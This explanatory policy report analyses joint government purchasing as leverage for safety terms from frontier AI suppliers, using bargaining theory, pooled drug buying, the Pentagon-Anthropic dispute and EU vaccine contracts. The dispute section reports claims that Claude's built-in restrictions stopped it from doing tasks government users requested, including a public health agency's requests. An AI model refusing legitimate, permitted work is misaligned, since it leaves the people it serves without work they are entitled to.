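# Joint purchasing by allied governments as leverage over frontier AI suppliers

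## What joint purchasing is and who proposes it for AI

Joint purchasing, also called joint procurement, means that several public bodies buy through one procedure or one negotiated contract. Governments often do it to pay less, and sometimes to get terms that a supplier would refuse any one of them. Many governments want such terms for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Examples include a chance to test a model before its release and a promise that the service will not stop without warning. Could governments that buy frontier AI together get safety and security terms that each fails to get alone?

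A single government may have little leverage over AI suppliers, as Britain's case shows. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It also needs Washington's goodwill, since the US has asked AI labs to hold back new models from the institute, according to *Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the British think tank IPPR.

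In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A buying coalition would instead require testing in its contracts. This would need no new AI legislation, but it would apply only to companies that want to sell to the coalition.

### Four degrees of commitment

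Joint purchasing comes in several forms, which differ in how much each member gives up. In the loosest form, governments agree on shared specifications and each writes them into its own tenders, but they have no obligations to one another. The supplier still faces one set of demands instead of twenty, and can less easily tell one buyer that the others never asked for the same thing.

Adding up demand goes a step further. Members report how much they expect to buy, and a lead buyer (the body that negotiates or signs for the coalition) takes the total to the market, but each member still buys separately. From 2023, the European Commission did this with gas. It pooled the import needs of European companies and matched them with sellers, and the companies signed their own contracts.

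In a framework contract, the lead buyer fixes terms such as price, liability and service levels in advance, and members place their own orders later under those terms. The volume usually isn't fixed, so the supplier can sell to members but isn't guaranteed any orders. The European Defence Agency negotiated framework contracts for artillery ammunition in 2023, and EU governments ordered shells under them.

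The most binding form is a joint order, in which the coalition commits to a quantity and a price and its members owe the money. The European Commission negotiated COVID-19 vaccine purchases for all 27 member states, largely through advance purchase agreements. These are contracts with a named supplier for a product not yet finished or approved, often with money paid up front.

A fourth precedent is office software, which is harder to place on this scale but resembles AI more closely than shells or gas do. The Dutch central government studied the privacy risks of Microsoft's and Google's products and then negotiated changes to the products on behalf of Dutch public bodies.

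The supplier gets more in return further along the scale. A shared specification brings it no revenue, while a joint order brings revenue it can borrow against. That difference would presumably matter to a company deciding whether to let outsiders examine an unreleased model.

### What a government buys when it buys frontier AI

"Buying AI" can refer to at least four purchases. The simplest is seats, which are licences for a chat assistant or coding tool, priced per civil servant per month. With metered access, an agency's own software sends requests to a model through a programming interface (an API), and the agency pays by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. Agencies often buy this through a cloud company they already have a contract with. Dedicated hosting reserves computing capacity for one customer, perhaps in a data centre on national soil or on a classified network.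 With custom work, the agency pays engineers to fit the model to its records, build tools around it and train the staff.

Some AI purchases are probably easier to pool than others. Governments know their headcounts, so they can add up the seats they need fairly easily. Next year's token bill is much harder to forecast. Several governments could share dedicated hosting, but they would have to agree on which country it sits in and whose law applies. Custom work can hardly be pooled at all, because a tax office and a hospital network want different things.

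The everyday forms of access also come with weak guarantees. Anton Leicht writes on AI strategy for middle powers (influential countries without the resources of the United States or China). In *Import Imperatives*, he writes that three channels dominate AI imports by volume of tokens: open-source models from abroad, API calls to foreign developers, and consumer subscriptions. He thinks none of them is reliable enough for an input of strategic importance. Customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access, and the sellers are young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and range of models. A ministry with ten thousand seats may have no guarantee of which model its staff will be using next year.

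As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the strongest publicly available models. Governments can buy from them directly or through the large cloud companies that resell access, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere sell less capable models. Chinese developers release near-frontier models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A coalition would therefore be negotiating with only a few sellers, nearly all under US jurisdiction.

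### Who has proposed pooled buying, and what for

The most detailed plan is *Middle power AI agency*, which Douglas Rediker wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, in September 2026. Rediker wants Europe, Japan, South Korea and others to commit a defined share of their public purchasing, in named categories and for a fixed period, and to open their tenders to one another's suppliers. They would start with critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. His model is Airbus, whose launch customers placed binding orders that the company could finance.

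The argument rests on the scale of public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of services, works and supplies a year. The Commission's July 2026 tender for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing sites, is backed by up to €10 billion of public money, or 0.5% of that amount. Purchasing also redirects money that governments have already budgeted, so it avoids the fights over common borrowing and national ratification that new EU funds bring. But the €2 trillion covers everything the public sector buys, including roads and hospital beds, so it is a poor measure of how much any AI company stands to lose. Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at about $5.4 trillion a year, of which AI-enabled products are a small though probably growing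 part.

Rediker also has a different aim. He wants to build up middle-power suppliers in physical and industrial AI, for systems such as power grids, ports and hospitals, where American platforms are less entrenched. He does not ask American developers to submit to tests. But his account of why joint projects fail is still relevant here. Gaia-X, a European attempt at a federated data and cloud infrastructure, had a standards association, little capital, and no product for which any single party was accountable. In the terms used above, it never got far beyond shared specifications. To avoid this, Rediker would let members keep their access to subsidised computing and to each other's tenders only while they go on contributing. He still expects Washington to resist, perhaps with licence conditions on advanced chips or pressure through security ties.

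Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, published by Tech Policy Press in August, asks what a finance ministry with a fixed sum should build at home, pool with neighbours or buy. Pooling suits countries whose individual demand is too small to interest a supplier, because together they can reach the size at which suppliers negotiate. Christoph lists terms that mostly help a buyer leave a supplier: contracts with several vendors, the right to move models and data elsewhere, source code lodged with a third party, and training places for the buyer's own engineers. He warns that a multi-vendor contract preserves an exit only if the buyer has tested the move. These terms address continuity and do not cover safety testing.

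Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, describes four strategies for middle powers in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a February research paper. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, hedge between several providers, or share with one another. Sharing includes collective bargaining with AI providers, joint purchases of computing power and harmonised procurement standards. Chatham House expects it to work best where states face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. It suggests that small groups such as the Nordic countries may manage this more easily than the EU, whose members still depend heavily on American cloud companies. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which Chatham House published in October, urges Britain to help advance cooperation among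 middle powers, of which joint buying would be only one form.

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern for the London defence institute RUSI, comes closer to linking joint purchasing with safety. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada that allies in Europe and Asia could join later. Shared public procurement would give the two countries more bargaining power, lower costs and systems that work together. The AI Security Institute and its Canadian counterparts would test whether companies meet the shared standards, and the results of joint trials of military systems would inform purchasing decisions. The plan mainly covers narrower applications and near-frontier models, so it would test what the two governments deploy, and it does not claim a right to examine a developer's next frontier model.

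There is an economic argument for why safety might need a paying customer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI agents make work cheap to carry out, the scarce resource becomes verification, meaning people's capacity to check what an agent did and take responsibility for it. Checking takes money and human time. A firm that skips it keeps the savings, while the risk from unverified systems falls partly on everyone else, so the market supplies too little checking. They want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good and to adopt liability rules that make firms bear extreme risks. Their argument could extend to joint purchasing. If the market underpays for verified systems, a large public buyer could pay for them, and a group of buyers could split a cost that benefits all of them. The model of verification costs does not establish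 whether developers would accept the money on those terms.

Brookings, Christoph and RUSI each supply part of the idea, but none of them makes a joint contract with a frontier developer conditional on pre-deployment testing access (a government body's right to test a model before its release).

### The alternative: secure access to American systems

Leicht proposes instead that middle powers import frontier models under agreements their governments negotiate with the major developers. He thinks these countries need the best models but cannot build them, because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent. Such an agreement is broader than a procurement framework contract. It covers what the government itself receives, and it also sets guarantees and conditions for the contracts that the country's private firms sign with the same developer. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries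 are an early version, though Leicht thinks most are too limited to supply a whole economy.

Leicht sorts the dangers for an importer into three levels. First, a supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version, and the remedy is to avoid depending on a single vendor. Second, a supplier may ration supply when computing power runs short. This is worse because nobody can stockpile AI output, though spreading purchases over several providers and places helps somewhat. Third, the exporting country may cut off access altogether, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. For this, Leicht offers only partial protection, such as secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a second-tier developer like Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies. A large joint order helps mainly with the first danger and perhaps with the second. It does much less about the third, because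 the exporting government makes that decision, not the seller.

The two approaches overlap, since Leicht also urges joint negotiations and several governments could sign one of his agreements together. They differ in where bargaining power comes from. Leicht looks mainly to bottlenecks in the supply chain, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, also finds leverage at these bottlenecks valuable in almost every future it considers. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* (Coleman and Lawrence) suggests that Britain offer sites and power for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to models. In all of these proposals, the government has something the AI industry needs besides money. Leicht has since grown less sure of his approach. *The Moonshot* still calls leverage and secure access deals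 the best shot available but concedes that they will not work in every scenario.

Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies combine their computing power and train competitive frontier models themselves instead of buying them. A credible plan to do this would also strengthen a buying coalition, because suppliers would find it harder to refuse a customer that might build its own models. But building them would cost far more than a procurement office.

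### Whether any coalition has bought frontier AI

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a coalition of governments jointly buying frontier AI. This finding is tentative because a small or classified purchase could easily have escaped notice. Christoph similarly reported in August that the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council could all pool their demand, but mostly negotiate with the same suppliers one by one. The EU does pool money to buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, but unlike those machines, a frontier model would still belong to its supplier, who could withdraw it.

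The closest thing to joint purchasing was an offer made by a supplier. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy recounts. The Carnegie account gives no sign that these countries had bargained for access as a group. G7 leaders have also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

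## When a bigger buyer gets better terms

In bargaining theory, a buyer's size can improve its terms, make no difference, or even worsen them. The outcome depends on the supplier's costs and on what each side could do without the other.

### How two parties split the gains

Suppose a ministry values a year of AI service at €130 million and the supplier spends €30 million to provide it. Their deal creates €100 million of value, and the price determines how the two sides split it. Each side also has an outside option, which is what it gets if negotiations fail. The ministry could buy a weaker model from a rival and come out €20 million ahead. The supplier could sell the same computing capacity to a bank for a profit of €40 million. Neither side will accept less than its outside option, which leaves a surplus of €40 million to bargain over.

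In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting the split, and economists still use it. Let *V* be the total value of the deal, *b* and *s* the outside options of the buyer and the supplier, and *B* and *S* what each ends up with. Nash's solution is the split of *V* that makes the product (*B* − *b*) × (*S* − *s*) as large as possible. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so both sides gain the same amount over their outside options:

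*B* = *b* + ½(*V* − *b* − *s*)

*S* = *s* + ½(*V* − *b* − *s*)

In words, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus. The ministry ends up with €40 million and the supplier with €60 million, at a price of €90 million. (If one side is more patient or a better negotiator, economists replace the half with some other fraction.)

Now suppose a better rival appears, perhaps a free downloadable model that is good enough for the job, and the ministry's outside option rises from €20 million to €40 million. The surplus shrinks to €20 million, the ministry gets €50 million, and the price falls by €10 million to €80 million, even though the ministry never uses the rival model.

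### When pooling changes the split

Ten such ministries may gain nothing by negotiating together. If each would take half of €40 million on its own, and the group takes half of €400 million, each ministry still gets €20 million. Walking away together would cost the supplier ten times as much as losing one ministry, but the ministries' combined loss would also be ten times as large.

That result holds only if the supplier's gains from each buyer add up. When they don't, Chipty and Snyder (1999) show in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, the effect of a merger between buyers depends on the shape of the supplier's surplus function, which is roughly the value the supplier gets from serving a given number of buyers, before counting what they pay. Merging strengthens the buyers' position if the function is concave, meaning each extra buyer adds less than the one before, and weakens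 it if the function is convex, meaning each extra buyer adds more.

Suppose a supplier sells to two buyers, nobody has an outside option, and the two sides in any negotiation always split the surplus equally. When the supplier negotiates with one buyer, it expects its deal with the other to go through, so they bargain only over the surplus this buyer adds to that deal. If the buyers merge, they bargain with the supplier over the entire surplus.

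| Supplier's surplus function | Value with one buyer (€m) | Value with both (€m) | Two separate buyers get (€m) | One merged buyer gets (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add up | 50 | 100 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 50 |
| Concave | 60 | 100 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 50 |
| Convex | 40 | 100 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 50 |

A concave function fits a supplier that is short of capacity. Serving the last customer is expensive, so that customer adds little gain. Every small buyer negotiates as if it were the last customer, and gets a poor deal. A merged buyer gets better terms because its order also includes earlier units that are cheaper to supply. A convex function fits a supplier with large set-up costs. Once other customers have covered those costs, one more is nearly pure gain, so each small buyer can bargain for good terms. A merged buyer can't count on others to cover the set-up costs, because the supplier might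 not recover them without its business.

Frontier AI has features of both. Computing capacity is tight. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on computing power it bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Tight capacity makes the concave case, in which pooling helps, more likely. But training a model or preparing it for a classified network is largely a one-off cost, which makes that case less likely.

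A shortage of capacity also weakens the buyers' threat to leave. *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations* explains that if rival sellers' costs rise as they produce more, a large buyer finds it relatively expensive to move its demand to them. One ministry could switch developers easily, but twenty governments switching in the same month would need a lot of spare chips at the new supplier. In that model, the large buyer's greater dependence on the supplier outweighs the supplier's greater dependence on the buyer, so size is no clear advantage.

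Field evidence suggests that whether large buyers get discounts depends heavily on competition among sellers. The bargaining experiment *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* summarizes two earlier industry studies, which found that large buyers got discounts where suppliers competed but not where a single supplier had a monopoly. Frontier AI lies between these cases, with three leading developers and several weaker ones.

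### A safety term that no single government can obtain

Pooling can matter differently for safety terms than for price, because many safety terms cost the supplier about the same whether they benefit one government or fifty.

Suppose a testing arrangement costs a developer €30 million once, for secure facilities, staff time and access for outside experts, and each of ten governments brings the developer €10 million in profit. If one government threatens to leave unless it gets the arrangement, the developer will refuse, because it would be spending €30 million to keep €10 million. The other nine would get the same answer if each made the threat separately. If all ten make it together, the same €30 million keeps €100 million in profit, so the developer is €70 million better off agreeing.

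This is consistent with the convex case, in which merging hurts buyers that face a supplier with large one-off costs. That case assumes that the other deals go through anyway, whereas here none of them would go through with testing included. Pooling gets the governments testing that they would otherwise not get, even if they then bargain less well over who pays for it.

The threat not to buy also has to be believable. If the ten governments badly need the model and the next best one is much worse, the developer may guess that they will buy it even without the testing. They could avoid this problem by paying for the testing themselves, at €3 million each, whereas a single government would have to pay the whole €30 million.

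Either way, members have a reason to leave the effort to others. Four governments would be enough to make the threat effective, since €40 million in profit exceeds €30 million in costs. The other six could stay out of the dispute, risk nothing, and receive the same tested model. If the governments pay instead, one that drops out saves €3 million, and the other nine can still cover the cost at about €3.3 million each. Economists call this free-riding, and if every government does it, no one pays. It is especially likely with safety terms, because a developer that fixes a dangerous flaw usually fixes it for every customer, including private companies and governments that never joined.

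A coalition can reduce free-riding by reserving some benefits for members, such as full test reports, guaranteed capacity during a shortage and longer notice before a model is retired. Free-riding differs from a side deal, in which a member buys separately from a supplier while the coalition is still negotiating with it, but both leave the coalition with less to offer.

### What pooled drug buying has achieved

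Medicines offer better data than software because many countries buy the same molecules under different systems. In *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020) used sales quantities and spending for forty important molecules in seven such countries over three years. Only some of the drugs went through centralised public purchasing, so the economists could estimate its effect on price. They found that centralised buying lowers prices substantially, but by less where supply is more concentrated among a few firms.

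That result is discouraging for buyers of frontier AI, but it concerns public purchasing within countries, while a coalition would pool across borders. *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) examines both kinds of pooling for antibiotics and drugs for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in 106 developing countries from 2007 to 2017. Pooling generally lowered prices. Pooling within a country worked best for large buyers in markets with many sellers, while international pooling worked best for small buyers and in concentrated markets.

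The second combination is closer to the situation of a country like Estonia or New Zealand when it buys from one of three American AI companies. But these price effects come from existing drugs, so they aren't evidence of whether a group of buyers could make a manufacturer change how it develops a product. The EU's vaccine contracts are a closer precedent, since they covered products still in development.

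### A billion dollars against Anthropic's revenue

Suppose a coalition spends $1 billion a year on models from Anthropic. Nolan reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its sales had been $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At the third-quarter rate, the coalition would account for about 1.5% of sales. If Anthropic kept growing as fast as it did between the second and third quarters, it would replace the coalition's business in about four days. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth over the same period by roughly $600 million, more than twice what the coalition would spend in a quarter.

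The Chipty–Snyder effect would probably be slight for a buyer with 1.5% of sales. The effect depends on how much the supplier's surplus function curves over the range of that buyer's purchases, and most curves are nearly straight over so short a range.

A buyer's leverage over a safety term depends less on its share of revenue than on how the profit at stake compares with the cost of the term. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, so a $1 billion customer might bring in around $150 million a year in profit, perhaps more if serving it adds little to research costs. That is several times the cost of the testing arrangement imagined above. But if a mandatory test delayed a new model and cost Anthropic 6% of a single quarter's sales, the loss would be as large as a full year of the coalition's spending. The coalition's business could therefore plausibly cover the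 cost of testers, secure rooms and reports, but probably not the cost of a long delay.

Besides revenue, governments can offer suppliers predictable demand. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and a multi-year public contract would make a small part of that less risky. Governments can also grant security approvals. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it Top Secret facility clearance. That clearance let the company support classified projects. A government's choice of model also influences its contractors, who may build the same model into their own products. These benefits might give a coalition more leverage than its licence fees do.

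The order comes from a dispute that tested the leverage of one very large customer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

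Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Those vendors were his outside option, in Nash's terms. He also threatened to do more than switch vendors. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling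 companies to supply goods essential to national security, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed within days.

The $200 million agreement was tiny next to Anthropic's sales, and the larger threat was that other customers might leave. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the ban, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It kept its two restrictions anyway. Its revenue then grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, but this doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because a court had suspended much of the ban on 26 March.

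Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but she stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a separate 2018 law on supply chain security. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

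On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

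The Pentagon, one of the world's largest customers, did not get the term it wanted from Anthropic, even with threats that went far beyond purchasing and that no coalition of foreign governments could make. But it was asking Anthropic to give up limits that the company considered part of its reason for existing. A coalition's request for testing access would probably meet less resistance from a company that already favours outside testing. The Pentagon also found it hard to do without Claude, since having many alternatives gives a buyer less leverage when one product is clearly better. On 4 March, after the designation, one of its under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and by April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

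The Pentagon had already obtained some of what a coalition might ask for. Before it approves a new Claude model for operational use, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. Once the model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. These rights cover the version the Pentagon is about to use, but give the department no say over when Anthropic releases a model to the public.

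### Buyer power can weaken safeguards

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove limits on a model's use. Hegseth had already told his staff in January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the pressure extended beyond Anthropic. A competitor that wants military business now has a reason to drop similar restrictions before being asked.

The Pentagon's supporters see this as ordinary prudence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if it depends on an AI vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court accepted much of this, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Lin, however, found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing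 its limits on the military version, and that a case in which Claude refused a public health agency's requests involved the ordinary commercial model.

Allied governments could easily end up making similar demands. Their defence ministries may dislike a supplier's restrictions as much as the Pentagon does, and a guarantee of uninterrupted service could make it harder for a developer to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A larger order gives more weight to whatever demands a coalition's members make, so they would have to agree on which safeguards to keep before negotiating.

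## How the EU bought COVID-19 vaccines together

Between August 2020 and November 2021, the European Commission signed 11 contracts with eight vaccine manufacturers on behalf of all 27 EU member states. The contracts covered up to 4.6 billion doses, at an expected cost of about €71 billion. Most of the vaccines had not been approved when the Commission signed, just as an AI model would not have been released when a coalition asked to test it.

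The fullest account of these purchases is *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), special report 19/2022 by the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending. Its auditors read the full contracts. The Commission published only redacted versions, and in July 2024 the EU's General Court partly annulled its decisions to withhold the redacted parts (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024).

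### The legal basis and the mandate

When the pandemic began, the EU's emergency support rules did not let the Commission buy supplies for member states. A 2013 EU decision allowed joint purchases of medical supplies, but the process was designed for preparing for a crisis and was too slow for one already under way.

On 14 April 2020 EU governments changed the emergency rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2020/521* (2020) allowed the Commission to buy jointly with member states, to buy on their behalf under an agreement with them, or to buy stock as a wholesaler and resell or donate it. The Commission bought the vaccines on the members' behalf, but it did not have a strategy for doing so until two months later.

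In the meantime Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had formed an alliance, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. The other 23 members risked getting their doses later. The European Commission's *EU Strategy for COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), published four days later, argued that no member state could finance enough vaccine development and production alone. With joint purchasing, manufacturers would save time by negotiating once instead of 27 times, and member states would not bid against each other. The Commission also expected it to give the EU more leverage over the industry. The Commission took over the four-country deal and, with negotiators from the member states, bargained with AstraZeneca for all 27.

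The member states signed an agreement with the Commission that set the rules for buying together. Its text, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020), provides for two kinds of advance purchase agreement, one giving members the right to buy doses and the other obliging them to buy. Before signing a contract with an obligation, the Commission had to send its terms to every member. Members then had five working days to opt out, and any that did not respond were treated as having agreed.

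Members also promised not to open their own negotiations with the same manufacturers, although Germany soon arranged extra doses for itself. A member that opted out could negotiate alone, but only after the Commission had signed. These rules made it harder for a manufacturer to split the group with separate offers during the talks. The Commission needed the support of at least four members to start negotiating with a company, and again to finance the resulting contract. Members would divide the doses in proportion to their populations.

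The down payments came from a fund of €2.9 billion, made up of €2.15 billion from the EU budget and €750 million from member states. By the end of 2021 the Commission had paid manufacturers more than €2.55 billion from it. A down payment counted towards the vaccine's price if the vaccine won approval, but the EU might not get all the money back if it failed. Member states paid the rest of the price and took over part of the manufacturers' liability for side effects.

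### From questionnaire to national order

A steering board with one representative from each member state oversaw the talks and approved each contract before it was signed. The Commission and one member state co-chaired the board. A joint negotiation team did the bargaining. It consisted of Commission officials and representatives of seven member states: Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. In practice, the team split into small groups, each of which included representatives of two countries and was responsible for one manufacturer.

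The Commission began with a market study, sending questionnaires to manufacturers and meeting some of them. Once the steering board agreed, the team opened preliminary negotiations, which ended in a non-binding term sheet covering price, volume, liability, and delivery and payment schedules. The Commission then invited the company to submit a formal tender, usually within ten days. A committee scored the tender, the two sides negotiated the full contract, and the Commission signed it. These last steps could take months. The Commission had finished exploratory talks with Moderna by 24 August 2020, according to a notice on WiredGov, a British public-sector news service, but did not sign until December.

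Minutes from November 2020, beginning with the European Commission's *Exceptional meeting of the Steering Board on CureVac contract* (2020), record how governments then placed their orders. On 18 November the Commission told members that most of them had until the 24th to opt out of the contract with CureVac, a German company. Members also adjusted their shares of each vaccine in what they called the "Bazaar", using a table that the Commission circulated. When Bulgaria wanted to rejoin the Johnson & Johnson contract after opting out, members rearranged their shares to find doses for it. Each government listed its quantities for each quarter on an order form and dealt directly with the manufacturer over payment and delivery.

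If member states wanted more doses, the Commission could exercise the options in a contract. It did so on 15 December 2020 for up to 100 million doses from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech and 80 million from Moderna, provided member states asked for them (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 15.12.2020*, 2020).

The European Court of Auditors found that, for the first nine contracts, the two sides had already agreed on the major points before the call for tenders, which added nothing to what they had agreed. The Commission partly disputes this. Its reply to the auditors, *L’UE et l’acquisition de vaccins contre la COVID-19*, says that difficult questions such as termination rights and contractual liability came up only in the formal tender stage.

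This order of events left a gap in the EU's knowledge of production. The negotiators did not examine companies' factories and suppliers before agreeing on a term sheet, and the tender period was too short for them to do so. About 40% of the points in the tender were for production capacity. All six companies that won contracts in 2020 got at least half marks on every criterion, and four got full marks for capacity in the EU, but the scores were a poor guide to how well the companies later delivered. The British and American teams included supply chain specialists. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors’ report on vaccine procurement discussed in European Parliament* reports that the audit's leader told the Parliament the EU's steering board had none. An AI coalition could make the same mistake by bringing in its model testers only after it had settled price and volume.

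### How the terms changed

About 2.4 billion of the 4.6 billion doses were contracted, and the rest were options. Eight of the 11 contracts were advance purchase agreements. The other three were ordinary purchase agreements, with Pfizer and Moderna, for vaccines that already had EU approval. The average cost was roughly €15 a dose.

The early contracts did little to ensure that doses arrived on time. Most of the 11 had only provisional delivery schedules, and four stated that the manufacturer was not liable for late deliveries. Five let the buyer end the contract or cancel orders if doses were late enough, but cancelling is of little use to a government that urgently needs the doses. Four of the more recent contracts added a discount on late doses as a penalty for delay.

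None of the eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave the EU priority if world demand exceeded supply. Instead, every contract included a warranty that the manufacturer had no conflicting contracts. Three later contracts also barred the manufacturer from making new commitments that would interfere with its EU deliveries. Two contracts from 2021 gave the EU priority from 2022 onward, with penalties for noncompliance.

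Rules on production sites also became stricter. The Commission wanted vaccines made in the EU, but the manufacturers' supply chains crossed borders, so six contracts allowed them to use named sites in the United States, Switzerland, Britain or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Four contracts required the company to inform the Commission if it planned to use further sites outside the EU, and four others required the Commission's consent before the company could use sites outside Europe.

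The improvement has at least two possible explanations. By 2021 the Commission had experienced a shortage and knew which clauses its earlier contracts lacked. The leading vaccines were also finished and in production, so their makers could promise firm deliveries at less risk. If the second explanation matters more, a coalition should expect weaker promises about an AI model still in training than about one already on sale.

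The EU got better terms in its later contract with Pfizer but paid more, as the price rose from €15 to €19 a dose. According to Agence Europe, a Commission official explained that the EU had negotiated the later contract in a more competitive market, and that the contract offered more flexible deliveries and vaccines adapted to new variants. The coalition had the same 27 members both times, so its size alone did not determine the price.

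The Commission also bypassed the usual process for its largest contract. In March 2021 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, conducted the preliminary negotiations with Pfizer herself, without the joint negotiation team. The talks led to an order for 900 million doses, with an option on 900 million more. The Commission gave the auditors no records of these talks, and an ombudsman opened an inquiry into her text messages with Pfizer's chief executive.

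### What Britain and the United States did differently

Britain and the United States bought from some of the same companies, each on its own. The European Court of Auditors compared their programmes with the EU's:

| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | 18 June 2020 | 17 April 2020 | 15 May 2020 |
| Doses secured | Up to 4.6 billion by November 2021 | 417 million by September 2021 | 1.7 billion by September 2021 |
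| Average cost per dose | About €15 | About £10 | About $17 |
| Priority over other customers | Only in two contracts from 2021, for supplies from 2022 | Clauses in four of the first five contracts | Legal priority ratings for all six manufacturers |
| Government work on production | Task force from February 2021 | £302 million for manufacturing capacity by November 2020 | Officials inside plants under five of six agreements |

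The American average is the government's total commitment of $28.2 billion divided by the number of doses. Each programme bought a different mix of vaccines, so the averages do not show which programme paid least for any one vaccine.

One of Britain's priority clauses covered only its initial order, and another covered only doses made in Britain. None of its first five contracts included penalties for late delivery. But Britain, with about a seventh of the EU's population, still obtained priority clauses, which the EU's advance purchase agreements lacked.

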